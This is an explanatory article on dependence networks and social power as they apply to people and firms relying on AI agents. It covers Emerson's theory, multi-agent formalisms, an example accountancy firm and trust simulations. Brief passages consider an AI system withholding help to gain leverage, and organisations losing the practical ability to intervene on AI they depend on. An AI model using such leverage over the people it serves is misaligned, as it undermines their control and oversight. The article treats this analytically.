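# Dependence networks and social power in human reliance on AI agents

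## What does it mean to depend on an AI agent?

A dependence network is a directed graph that records who needs whom. Each arrow runs from a party with a goal to a party able to help with it, and its label names the goal and the action or resource that would serve it. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies autonomous programs sharing an environment, developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why a self-interested agent would seek help from another and what the other could ask in return. Sociologists had supplied part of the answer thirty years earlier by proposing that one party's power over another comes from the other's need.

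The same reasoning applies to people and organisations that hand work to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through software, for instance by searching a database, sending a message or changing a file. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, use the wider term "artificial agents", which also covers recommender systems and decision-support tools. The theory of dependence is old and well developed, but measurements of dependence on AI are partial, and no complete dependence network for AI seems to exist. Statements about who holds power over whom in this field are therefore mostly applications of the theory rather than findings.

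### Reliance and dependence

Depending on an AI agent means needing its actions or resources to reach a goal, because you lack them yourself or could replace them only with great difficulty or expense. This is narrower than relying on an agent, which means using it for a task. A professional translator who corrects an agent's first draft of a contract relies on the agent but doesn't depend on it, because she reads both languages and could do the whole job by hand if she spent another afternoon on it. A traveller who can't read the local script and points his phone at a sign to check his platform does depend on AI, because he couldn't find out what the sign says without the phone, a phrasebook or a bilingual passer-by.

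In this vocabulary, a goal is a state of the world that a party wants to bring about, an action is something a party can do to change the world, and a resource is a tool or material that an action uses. Sichman and Demazeau (2001) explain in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* why they distinguish actions from resources. Someone who needs an English word in Portuguese can ask a bilingual colleague to translate it or to lend them a dictionary. Translating the word interrupts the colleague's work and lending the dictionary does not, so the translation is the greater burden. AI can be provided as either an action or a resource. A company performs an action each time it answers a query on its own machines, but it hands over a resource only once when it lets someone download a model.

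Accounts of dependence differ on how much worse the alternatives must be before reliance counts as dependence. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) distinguishes strong dependence, where one agent needs another, from weak dependence, where it is only better off relying on the other. By that standard the translator is weakly dependent. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), which extends the theory to humans and artificial agents together, counts an agent as dependent even when its own means are only "less convenient to use". Taken literally, that makes almost every use of a tool a case of dependence, so the term no longer distinguishes the translator from the traveller. Requiring the alternatives to be much worse would distinguish them, but someone would have to decide how much worse is enough. In *Power-Dependence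 Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) avoided a cut-off by treating dependence as a matter of degree and including the cost of the alternatives when assessing it.

Whether someone depends on an agent also changes with the goal. Suppose the translator manages eight pages a day by hand and thirty with the agent, and the contract runs to forty pages. With no deadline, she can finish it alone. If the client wants it in two days, she can translate only sixteen pages by herself, so she depends on the agent even though her skills haven't changed. Clients and employers can therefore create dependence by expecting the faster pace. Describing someone as "dependent on AI" is also incomplete unless the description includes the goal.

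Other fields define dependence differently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use Among Software Engineers* (2026) describes it as functional, repeated use that may reduce independent thinking over time. Under that definition, the translator, who uses AI every day, looks dependent, and the traveller, who uses it once, does not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating when one should not. Its example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to act differently. That programmer overrelies on the model without depending on it, and the traveller would still need AI translations even if he distrusted all of them.

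Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs of "situational disempowerment", by which they mean inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not one's own, and actions at odds with one's values. They do not regard a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation as less empowered. That person does, however, now depend on the satellites and whoever runs them. A low rate of disempowerment in this sense is therefore compatible with a great deal of dependence.

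### The system, the operator and its suppliers

When someone "depends on an AI", there are at least three things they might need. The first is the AI system, which produces the output, such as a translation. The second is the operator, the company or body that runs the system and decides who may use it and on what terms. The third is the operator's own suppliers, such as a chip maker or a cloud company that rents out computers.

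If the system breaks down, the traveller may miss his train, but nobody is demanding anything of him. The operator can raise the price, change the terms or close his account. The cloud company can stop his app by withholding computing capacity from the operator, though it has never dealt with him. He may not know that the company exists, but he still depends on it, since dependence relations, as Sichman and Demazeau put it, hold whether or not the agents are aware of them.

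Writers on AI often treat the AI system and the firm behind it as one party. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to systems that store a user's history and describe the user's partner as "the AI (and the organization behind it)". In one of their scenarios, a user contests a refused loan, and the provider cites archived conversations that the user has no copy of. Treating firm and system as one partner works well there because the firm both holds the archive and makes the decision.

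A user can depend on an AI system without depending on the company that operates it, and vice versa. If two companies offer the same model on similar terms, a customer whose work requires that model depends on the system but could leave either company. Another customer has years of files and settings stored with one operator, which swaps in a new model every few months. That customer depends on the operator but not on any particular model. A traveller who has downloaded a translation model onto a phone needs the software, but no operator can switch it off. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) defined both social and non-social dependence in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, and the downloaded model fits most naturally in the non-social category, along with a phrasebook.

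Whether an AI system could itself gain from someone's need is a harder question. Besides being needed, the system would have to have something to ask for and a way to withhold help until the person agrees.

### Power to and power over

In ordinary speech, "power" covers both what a party can do for itself and what it can make others do. Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005), in *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason About Being Part of a Group*, derive the second from the first. They start with a single agent, which has the power to print if it has a printer, knows how to print and has permission to do so. To make full use of that power, it must also believe it has the power and be able to commit to acting on it.

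Now a second agent wants a document printed and does not know how. If the first agent is the only one that can print, the second depends on it. The first agent is no better at printing than before, but it can now grant or refuse something that another party wants. This ability to help or block another party's goals is called social power. Carabelea and colleagues then suppose that the second agent is good at negotiating in online markets. Because the second agent needs its document, the printer's owner can get it to negotiate on the owner's behalf, even though negotiating has nothing to do with printing. Emerson likewise declined to restrict power to one domain of action. Social power is called leverage when its holder can use it to change what the dependent party does or accepts. For example, an operator that people need for translation might use leverage to obtain their data or their consent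 to new terms.

In this account, an agent can have the equipment and know-how and still depend on another for permission to use them. Many customers of AI operators are in roughly that position. A firm may have staff trained to use an AI agent and software built around it, and lose the use of all of it when the operator suspends the account.

Researchers disagree about whether power over an agent depends on what that agent believes. Carabelea and colleagues define power over an agent as that agent's belief that it depends on another, so a dependence nobody has noticed confers no power. For Sichman and Demazeau, the power relation is as objective as the dependence. The dispute matters less if we distinguish social power from leverage. A cloud company has social power over the traveller because it can stop his app whatever he believes. It has leverage only if a threat to stop the app would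 change his behaviour, which requires him to believe both that the company could do it and that he would miss the app.

### Where the theory comes from

Emerson argued in 1962 that power lies in the relation between two parties, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He criticised social scientists for treating power as an attribute of persons and calling a ranking of those persons a power structure. He proposed that one party's dependence on another rises with how much the first wants what the second controls, and falls with how easily the first can get it elsewhere. The second party's power over the first equals that dependence. For example, a home builder depends on a lender to the extent that he wants the house and has no other source of capital. Emerson also described two children who have only each other to play with until a third moves in and befriends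 one of them. The befriended child comes to dominate the other because only the befriended child now has another playmate. Emerson also reported experimental support: conformity to a group rose with members' investment in it and fell with their acceptance in other groups.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the argument to organisations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, illustrate it with General Motors, which needed car bodies that it could not readily buy in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer. Pfeffer and Salancik describe how organisations manage such dependence, from keeping a second supplier to buying the first one outright. Their book was very influential, but Davis and Cobb see a weakness in the evidence, much of which compared whole industries.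 One finding was that rival firms shared board members more often in concentrated industries, although American law has forbidden rivals to share directors since 1914. The pattern probably came from industry categories so broad that they grouped drug makers with perfume makers. A study of dependence on AI that treated "the technology sector" as a single unit would run the same risk.

The multi-agent tradition began separately, in Rome. d'Inverno and Luck (2004), in *Evaluating Social Dependence Networks*, credit the underlying theory of social power to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose first paper on it dates from 1990. With two colleagues he soon gave dependence a logical definition, which Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, restate. Agent $x$ depends on agent $y$ for an action $a$ that serves a goal $p$ when

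$$\text{GOAL}(x,p)\;\wedge\;\neg\text{CANDO}(x,a)\;\wedge\;\text{CANDO}(y,a)\;\wedge\;\big(\text{DONE-BY}(y,a)\Rightarrow\text{EVENTUALLY}(p)\big)$$

In words, $x$ wants $p$ but cannot do $a$, $y$ can do $a$, and $p$ will come about if $y$ does it. In their example, an office's e-mail server has failed, and John, who wants to send a message, needs Carol to restart the server because she can and he cannot. For the traveller, $p$ is knowing what the sign says, $a$ is producing a translation, and $y$ is the operator of the app.

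Emerson's theory has quantities for how much someone wants a thing and how available it is elsewhere, but includes little about how the thing helps. The multi-agent version adds detail about the parties by listing each agent's goals, actions and resources. Sichman and Demazeau added plans, the sequences of actions an agent intends to use to reach a goal. Including plans shows that the same person depends on different parties according to how he intends to proceed. A traveller needs a translation if he plans to read the sign, but not if he plans to follow the crowd.

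The multi-agent researchers also added belief, recording separately what each agent needs and what it thinks it needs. The children in Emerson's example, by contrast, drift into their new positions without needing to understand them. The gap between real and believed need is easy to find among AI users. A participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reported feeling "almost helpless" at times without a chatbot while knowing "logically" that they could learn new things without one. By that person's own account, their believed dependence exceeds their real dependence. An organisation can make the opposite mistake by assuming that its staff could take the work back, even though the people who knew how to do it have left.

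Emerson's version also has an advantage, which is that it accounts for alternatives. The logical definition above only determines whether a dependence exists, so John would still depend on Carol even if ten other colleagues could restart the server. Emerson's notion of availability captures how those ten affect Carol's bargaining position. An analysis of AI needs the explicit goals and plans to identify who depends on whom, and the alternatives to judge how much power that dependence gives the other side.

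Formal authority can hide the power that dependence creates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, yet finds it ever harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The passage is an argument and offers no data, but it fits the theory closely, since the right to stop using something is of little use to a party that cannot manage without it. Such power is also hard to observe. Emerson noted that it shows only when its holder makes a demand that the other party would rather refuse, so a record of open conflicts would miss most of it. Two questions about AI remain open, namely which structures of dependence give leverage to operators, their suppliers or the systems themselves, and which measurements could track that leverage before anyone uses it.

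## How is a dependence network built?

To draw a dependence network, you need to know each party's goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and the plans it could follow. A program can work out the arrows from those lists. An early one, DEPNET, computed the dependence relations among artificial agents that shared a world. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) describes a later system in which every agent builds a private network from its own beliefs and uses it to decide which goal to pursue and whom to ask for help. Because agents can join or leave at any moment, each agent has to keep recalculating its network.

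### Sorting goals and finding suppliers

Sichman's example is a research laboratory whose five members write and review articles. Each member keeps an entry on every colleague, listing that colleague's goals, actions and plans. (Resources belong in the entry too, but the example leaves them out.) The plan for reviewing an article is to analyse it. The plan for writing one on multi-agent systems is to write the main section and then typeset the text in LaTeX, a document-preparation language that only some of the members know.

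For each goal, an agent checks whether it has a plan at all, and then whether there is a plan in which it can perform every action itself. A single plan of that kind makes the agent autonomous for the goal, even if its other plans would require help. If every plan contains something it cannot do, it is dependent. Together with the trivial case in which the agent doesn't have the goal, this gives four "goal situations": no goal, no plan, autonomous and dependent. Here are some of the laboratory's rows:

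| Researcher | Goal | Plan | Action the researcher cannot perform | Goal situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent specialist | Review a programming article | Analyse it | None | Autonomous |
| Multi-agent specialist | Write a multi-agent article | Write the main section, then typeset it | Typesetting | Dependent |
| Telecoms specialist | Review a signal-processing article | Analyse it | Analysing signal-processing work | Dependent |
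| Telecoms specialist | Review a software-engineering article | Analyse it | Analysing software-engineering work | Dependent |
| Junior researcher | Write a multi-agent article | None | – | No plan |

The agent then looks up who can perform the missing action. The multi-agent specialist finds three colleagues who know LaTeX. The telecoms specialist finds one colleague who can analyse signal-processing work, and nobody who can analyse software engineering. Because of cases like the software-engineering review, Sichman and Demazeau separate being dependent for a goal from depending on somebody. In simplified notation, agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ for goal $g$ when

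$$\text{DEP}(i,g)\;\wedge\;\exists p\in P_i(g)\;\exists a\in p:\;\neg\text{can}(i,a)\wedge\text{can}(j,a)$$

where $P_i(g)$ is the set of plans that $i$ has for $g$. In words, $i$ cannot reach the goal alone, and at least one of its plans contains an action that $j$ can perform and $i$ cannot. The telecoms specialist is dependent for the software-engineering review, but no colleague satisfies the rest of the condition. The need is real and gives nobody power.

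Sichman and Demazeau call a plan feasible if each of its actions can be performed by some agent in the society, and a goal achievable if the agent has a feasible plan for it. Their agents choose the most important achievable goal, then the feasible plan with the lowest cost. An agent may therefore drop its most important goal when the only agent able to perform an action the goal requires leaves the society.

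### Finding a partner who will agree

An arrow in the network records a need, but the other party may still refuse to help. The agents in DEPINT do not help each other out of kindness, so each one looks for something it could offer in return. For a goal that it cannot reach alone, an agent places every other agent in one of six "dependence situations":

- Independence: it does not need this partner for the goal.
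- Unilateral dependence: it needs the partner, and the partner needs nothing from it.
- Locally believed mutual dependence: the two need each other for the same goal, but only the agent's own plans imply this.
- Mutually believed mutual dependence: the plans that the agent attributes to the partner imply it as well.
- Locally believed reciprocal dependence: the two need each other for different goals, but only the agent's own plans imply this.
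- Mutually believed reciprocal dependence: the partner's presumed plans imply it as well.

The phrase "mutually believed" is a little misleading, since one agent reaches all six conclusions on its own and only infers what its partner would conclude. To keep the calculation manageable, an agent starts with its own plans and considers its partner's only after finding that each needs the other.

The telecoms specialist and the signal-processing specialist each have to review an article in the other's field, and each can see from both points of view that they need each other. This is a mutually believed reciprocal dependence, and they can swap reviews. In *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, Sichman and Demazeau illustrate mutual dependence with a doctoral student who needs an advisor's signature to enrol. The advisor wants the student in the research team, so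 both want the student to enrol.

Agents prefer mutual to reciprocal dependence because partners who share a goal don't have to worry that one will accept the other's help and not return it. They also prefer a dependence that the partner can see, because they don't have to convince the partner that it exists.

Sichman ran the laboratory example with the multi-agent specialist taking the initiative. The specialist had three goals, which were an article linking multi-agent systems to social simulation (importance 30), an article on multi-agent systems alone (20) and the programming review (10). While alone in the system, the specialist chose the review, the only achievable goal. When the telecoms and signal-processing specialists arrived, both of whom knew LaTeX, the multi-agent article became achievable, and the multi-agent specialist asked each of them to typeset it. Both refused because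 they had nothing to gain, and the multi-agent specialist went back to the review. Then the junior researcher, who also knew LaTeX, arrived and agreed at once, because the junior also wanted a multi-agent article and had no plan for producing one.

These runs show that the program follows its rules, but they are not evidence of how people choose partners. The laboratory has no money. If it did, the specialist could have offered to pay for the typesetting, and both refusals might have become exchanges. This matters for applying the method to commercial services, where almost every purchase looks like reciprocal dependence because the seller needs revenue and the buyer needs the service.

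### Possible helpers and necessary ones

Like the definition by which John depended on Carol to restart the server, the condition given above ignores alternatives, so the multi-agent specialist depends on each of the three colleagues who know LaTeX. d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, noticed this problem when they rewrote the theory in Z, a language for specifying software. In their view the original relation records only a possibility of help. They suggested reserving "dependency" for cases in which every plan for the goal requires the other agent's assistance:

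$$\forall p\in P_i(g)\;\exists a\in p:\;\text{can}(j,a)\wedge\neg\text{can}(i,a)$$

This formula is stricter, but it does not solve the LaTeX case. The specialist has one plan for the article, the plan includes typesetting, and three colleagues can typeset, so all three still qualify. To exclude replaceable helpers, we have to add that nobody else can perform the action. Party $i$ then needs party $j$ in particular when

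$$\forall p\in P_i(g)\;\exists a\in p:\;\text{can}(j,a)\wedge\forall k\neq j:\neg\text{can}(k,a)$$

where $P_i(g)$ now contains only feasible plans, of which there must be at least one, and $k$ ranges over every party, including $i$. A removal test, which deletes a party and counts the goals that fail, checks for the same thing.

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* distinguishes an OR-dependence, in which any one of several suppliers is enough, from an AND-dependence, in which the agent needs all of them. The multi-agent specialist has an OR-dependence on the three colleagues who know LaTeX. If one colleague could write the article's social-simulation section and a different one could typeset it, the specialist, who can do neither, would have an AND-dependence on them. If a network shows only arrows, three arrows might mean that the agent has two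 spare suppliers or that any one of three parties could stop it.

Other gaps in the theory are harder to repair. d'Inverno and Luck point out that it does not cover sharing a resource, such as a printer that a manager is always allowed to use first, and that it cannot represent two agents lifting a table together. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, found that the theory still lacked mathematical foundations and proposed using game theory to supply them.

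### The example firm

To illustrate the method, suppose a small accountancy firm has three goals: scheduling its staff, drafting its clients' tax returns and answering clients' queries. The office manager schedules the staff without help. For tax returns, the firm can use AI agents A or B, which belong to different operators. Only A can answer client queries, because it alone has the record of each client's documents and past questions. Both operators run their agents on machines rented from the same cloud company, C.

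| Goal | Plans | What the firm lacks | Goal situation | Parties required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule staff | The manager draws up the schedule | Nothing | Autonomous | None |
| Draft tax returns | A drafts them, or B drafts them | Drafting | Dependent | (A or B) and C |
| Answer client queries | A answers from the client history | Answering, and the client history | Dependent | A and C |

For tax returns, Sichman and Demazeau's condition yields an arrow to A and an arrow to B. The stricter condition yields neither, since the firm could do without either one. It does yield an arrow to C, because C is part of both plans:

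$$(A\wedge C)\vee(B\wedge C)\;=\;(A\vee B)\wedge C$$

The firm's second contract protects it if A breaks down or A's operator closes the account, but not if C fails. The firm has no alternative at either level for client queries.

C does not appear in the firm's own plans, in which A or B drafts the returns. To find it, you have to repeat the procedure with each operator as the dependent party and ask what that operator needs to run its agent. C in turn depends on chip makers and electricity companies, so whoever draws the network must decide where to stop. Stopping at the operators would leave out C and make the firm look safer than it is.

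As d'Inverno and Luck interpret the theory, a party owns a resource if it can use it whenever it needs to. In that sense the client history belongs to A's operator, even though the firm may well own the records in law. The laboratory example leaves out resources, so it would not have shown this. If the firm kept a usable copy of the history and B could read it, client queries would have the same structure as tax returns.

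Arrows also run in the other direction, because each operator wants revenue and the firm can pay. But each operator could serve a thousand firms like this one. Under the original condition, A's operator depends on every firm that could pay it, so its relation with the example firm counts as reciprocal. Under the stricter condition, it doesn't depend on any particular firm. If it had a thousand equal customers, losing one would cost it 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while the firm would lose its only means of answering clients.

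The classification also depends on whether paying a fee counts as an action, because Sichman and Demazeau, for simplicity, use only actions, and not resources, to classify relations as mutual or reciprocal. The firm's dependence on A is reciprocal if paying is an action, but unilateral if the fee is treated as a resource. Neither label shows how lopsided the relation is, so the theory adds a measure of negotiation potential that accounts for rival customers.

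### What the parties believe

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* adds two layers of belief to the facts that have made up the example firm's network so far. It starts from objective dependence, which again means that one party cannot perform a task and another can, but it defines ability by probability. A party has power over a task if its probability of success exceeds a high threshold, lacks power if the probability falls below a lower one, and has uncertain power in between. Suppose A drafts 85 returns in 100 correctly. A is then a supplier of tax returns if the upper threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9, so two analysts could draw different networks from the same facts.

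The next layer is believed dependence, which here covers both what a party thinks it needs from others and what it thinks they need from it. These beliefs determine whom the party approaches and what it offers, but whether the arrangement works depends on the actual dependences. A party can believe in a dependence that doesn't exist or overlook a real one.

In an unseen dependence, a party needs another without believing that it does. It may overrate its own powers. For example, the firm's manager might assume that the staff could answer queries from the office files, when the files do not contain the history. Or it may overlook the other party's powers, as the manager would by assuming that each operator owns its machines and that C is not involved. It may also make both mistakes. The case is slightly different if the manager has never heard of C, because the manager then has no belief about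 C to correct.

In an imagined dependence, a party believes that it needs another when it does not, or when the other could not help anyway. The manager might underrate the office and think that scheduling requires A. She might also overrate B and think that it could take over client queries if A became too expensive. The second mistake is more dangerous for the firm, because she would be counting on an OR-dependence that does not exist and would find out only after leaving A.

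The article argues that an agent does not really have a power unless it knows it does, which complicates its distinction between real and imagined dependence. On that view, a manager who wrongly believes that scheduling requires A does depend on A until somebody corrects her. Her dependence would be imagined in one sense and real in another, and an analyst who measured only her behaviour could not tell the two apart.

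Sichman's final run shows an imagined dependence and its correction. The multi-agent specialist's helpful colleagues have left, and a social-simulation researcher has joined. The specialist wrongly infers that the newcomer can write the social-simulation section and typeset the article. The most important goal now looks achievable, so the specialist proposes it, but the newcomer replies that it cannot write the section. The specialist deletes that skill from the newcomer's entry and eventually returns to the programming review.

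The correction works because the agents never lie and have complete and correct knowledge of themselves. An agent's report about its own skills therefore outranks what others infer. Sichman and Demazeau give the example of Mike, who wants Aldo's help in translating a book into Portuguese. If Aldo says he doesn't speak Portuguese, Mike should believe him, but Mike should be more careful if John says that Aldo doesn't speak it, because John may want to translate the book himself.

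The rule is much less safe for someone buying an AI service. B's operator has reason to exaggerate what B can do because it wants the firm's business, and it may not know how B would perform on this firm's queries. The manager would learn more by giving B twenty old queries and checking the answers. Sichman recognised that agents who could cheat would need a different rule for revising beliefs.

Unseen dependence can be harder to correct because it may never lead to a conversation. Sichman and Demazeau describe a case in which one agent wrongly believes that it does not need a second, and the second is autonomous and has no reason to make contact. The second agent has social power over the first, and possibly neither will ever find out. If the second agent needed something for a goal of its own, its request might expose the mistake. The example firm and C similarly have no dealings with each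 other, so the manager would probably get the first hint of the dependence from an outage at C.

The remaining layer is what each party believes the other believes, which can affect what they do even when the objective network stays the same. Suppose the manager wrongly thinks that B could answer client queries. If A's operator knows this, it may expect her to leave when the price goes up, even though leaving would hurt her, so it has a reason to keep the price down or tell her the truth about B. If the operator instead assumes she knows that B can't answer the queries, it may raise the price, expect her to pay, and lose a customer who had no good alternative.

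### Do agents do better by using the network?

Sapienza and Falcone, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Learned, Pre-existing, and Partial Knowledge in Dependence Networks*, tested how well agents do when they can use dependence. The study followed up a smaller simulation they published in 2023, in which three agents labelled human and three labelled artificial moved coloured blocks onto a table. Each agent's goal was a stack of two blue blocks with two light blocks beside it. The human agents could handle only cylinders and cones, the artificial agents could handle only cubes and spheres, and many blocks belonged to other agents, so the agents often needed each other. An agent posted its needs on a shared board and traded help with agents that needed something from it.

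Agents also differed in competence, and they estimated each other's competence from past successes $s$ and failures $f$ as

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

An agent with three successes and one failure would score 0.67. Each agent had a trust threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and ignored any partner whose score fell below it. A partner scoring 0.67 would therefore be acceptable to all agents except those with a threshold of 0.75. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

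In the first experiment, the least selective agents scored 9.3 per cent higher than the most selective, and the middle group scored 6.3 per cent higher than the most selective. The least selective agents chose worse partners, who completed 53 per cent of the tasks given to them, compared with 76 per cent for the most selective group's partners. But the least selective agents handed over five times as many tasks. They were not penalised for failures and could try again. A selective agent that found no acceptable partner had to leave the task undone.

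The order reversed in the second experiment, where agents could use dependence only once. The most selective agents now performed 3.15 per cent better than the least selective and completed 0.3 more tasks on average. Trust may matter more when agents get only one chance, but the researchers also changed how agents chose partners. In the first experiment, agents approached acceptable partners in order of estimated competence, so even an undemanding agent began with the best one available. In the second, they picked at random among the partners above their threshold. That change alone would hurt the least selective agents, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of having only one chance.

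The third experiment kept both changes and widened the gap in competence between partners, with three agents at 0.9 and three at 0.4. The researchers compared only the lowest and highest thresholds. The most selective agents completed 0.35 more tasks on average than the least selective, and their partners succeeded 78 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent. Choosing among all the agents at random would give about 65 per cent, so the lowest threshold, 0.25, did almost nothing to screen out weak partners. Even so, being selective raised the overall score only slightly.

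The first result arose largely because failure cost the agents nothing, which is a poor assumption for the example firm. A wrong tax return can bring a penalty, and a client who receives bad advice may not come back. The follow-up simulation partly addressed this by giving agents money, which they spent to delegate tasks and earned by doing tasks for others. Each of its 30 agents started with 10 units. Without prior training, the least selective agents reached 3.41 goals on average and finished with 7.63 units, while the most selective reached 2.31 goals and finished with 13.17. Which group did better depends on what a goal is worth. An agent could still lose only its fee and its time, whereas a bad tax return can cost far more than the price of drafting it.

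The follow-up also measured what happens when agents know about only part of the world and so miss some of the partners and resources they could use. When half the agents could see only a quarter of the world, they reached 0.85 goals on average, while the fully informed half reached 3.52. The informed agents did better than when fewer agents were restricted, because the restricted agents left more blocks for them to take. Sapienza and Falcone left false beliefs, as opposed to missing information, for future work, so the simulations do not show what a manager would lose by wrongly counting on B.

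Neither simulation can show how depending on an AI agent differs from depending on a person. The humans and robots all reasoned in the same way, and none acted maliciously. They differed only in the shapes they could move, so swapping their labels would have changed nothing. In the 2023 version, every agent also performed one action per round, which made a helper's time scarce whether it was a human or a robot. An operator that can serve a thousand firms at once doesn't have this limit. It can also learn how much every firm uses its agent, while each firm sees only its own use.

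## When does dependence give one party power over another?

A dependence network shows who needs whom, but not what each party could demand in return for its help. The example firm depends on AI agents for both tax returns and client queries, but its manager could more easily refuse a price rise for the tax returns, because A's operator has a rival for that work.

Emerson expressed the link between need and power in two equations. If $P_{xy}$ is the power of $x$ over $y$, and $D_{yx}$ is the dependence of $y$ on $x$, then

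$$P_{xy}=D_{yx}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{yx}=D_{xy}$$

Power here is the amount of resistance from $y$ that $x$ could overcome. Dependence rises with how much $y$ wants what $x$ controls and falls with how easily $y$ can get it elsewhere. Emerson treated how the two combine as an empirical question, so his rule implies that the firm's contract with B's operator weakens A's operator but doesn't determine by how much.

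Both equations apply at once, so two parties can have a great deal of power over each other. Emerson calls the difference $P_{xy}-P_{yx}$ a power advantage, and a relation is balanced when the difference is zero. Balanced relations can still involve very different amounts of power. Emerson compares two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, the American students who committed a murder together in 1924. Neither pair need have a dominant partner, but Leopold and Loeb could each exert far more control over the other than the friends could. Similarly, if a small operator built an agent for the example firm and had no other customer, either party could ruin the other by leaving.

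### How a power advantage shrinks or grows

Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable, because an advantage invites its holder to use it and the weaker party then looks for relief. There are two dependences in the relation and two quantities behind each, which gives four ways to restore the balance:

| Change | Emerson's illustration | What the example firm could do about A's operator |
|---|---|---|
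| The weaker party wants the goal less | A dominated child loses interest in playing together | Stop offering to answer queries |
| The weaker party finds alternatives | The child makes a new friend | Keep a usable copy of the client history and let B read it |
| The stronger party comes to want more from the weaker one | A group gives status to valued members who could easily leave | Offer public praise that the operator can use in its marketing |
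| The stronger party loses alternatives | Workers organise and deal with an employer as one | Negotiate jointly with the operator's other customers |

The firm could drop the service or copy its records on its own, assuming the operator lets it export them. Joint negotiation is harder because enough members must join. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) illustrates this with four peasants who sell their labour to one landowner. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total hours they offer, and an hour of work costs a peasant 1. If each peasant decides alone, each earns about 14.4 after costs. If two of them form a union and maximise their joint earnings, they cut their hours and the wage rises, but only the other two benefit. The members then earn about 11.3 each and the outsiders 22.6. All four peasants earn 22.6 only if they all join. Similarly, if a few accountancy firms boycotted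 A's operator, they would lose the service, while any concession they won might go to every customer.

A weaker party can also become more comfortable without becoming less dependent. Emerson calls this cost reduction. In his example, a young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and a man who is also seeing other women makes sexual demands of her. Revising her moral views would make this demand less painful but leave her just as exposed to his next one, whereas losing interest in dating would reduce his power over her. The firm's manager might likewise get used to sharing client data with A's operator. She would then complain less, and anyone who judged the operator's power by her complaints would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

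The stronger party can try to increase the other's dependence. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* describes several ways to do this. One agent can deprive another of a skill or resource, give it a new goal that it can't reach alone, or persuade it that competitors are less able or less willing to help. Some of these methods change only what the other party believes. If A's operator convinced the manager that B drafts tax returns badly, she would act as if A were her only supplier, even though B's performance had not changed.

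### Why the middle of a chain is weak

Emerson's equations describe a pair, but each party's alternatives lie elsewhere in the network. Suppose five traders stand in a row: Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva. Each can trade only with a neighbour and can make only one deal per round. Cleo is in the middle, so she is closest on average to the others. She can make Ben and Dan compete to trade with her, but if she asks Ben for a large share of the gains, he can turn to Ana, who has no other partner and will accept very little. Dan can do the same with Eva.

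A common measure of network importance, eigenvector centrality, gives a high score to parties whose neighbours have high scores. It satisfies

$$\lambda x_i=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the score of party $i$, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ can trade and 0 if they cannot. Bozzo and Franceschet (2018), in *A theory on power in networks*, proposed a counterpart for power that replaces each neighbour's score with its reciprocal:

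$$x_i=\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{x_j}$$

A party is now powerful if it has many neighbours and they have little power. The definition is recursive, because each neighbour's power depends on the power of its own neighbours.

For the chain of five, this equation has no exact solution. Ana's only neighbour is Ben, so her power is the reciprocal of his, and the reciprocal of her power is Ben's power. Ben's equation then requires his power to equal itself plus the reciprocal of Cleo's, which is impossible. Bozzo and Franceschet show that a solution exists only if every link belongs to some set of separate pairs and closed loops that together cover the whole network. Their repair is to add a small number to the diagonal of the matrix $A$, which amounts to giving every trader a little power that does not come from the network. With their value of 0.15, the equation gives these scores:

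| Network | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power in a chain of three | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Power in a chain of four | 0.71 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.71 | – |
| Power in a chain of five | 0.60 | 2.87 | 0.87 | 2.87 | 0.60 |
| Centrality in a chain of five (highest score set to 1) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

In the chain of five, Cleo has the highest centrality but less than a third of Ben's power. Ben's score changes across the three chains even though he has the same two neighbours in each. He is weaker in the chain of four than in the chain of three because Cleo can turn to Dan. He recovers some power in the chain of five because Dan can turn to Eva and so bargain harder with Cleo. Bozzo and Franceschet advise care in comparing scores from different networks, so the order within each row is more reliable than the size of the changes between rows.

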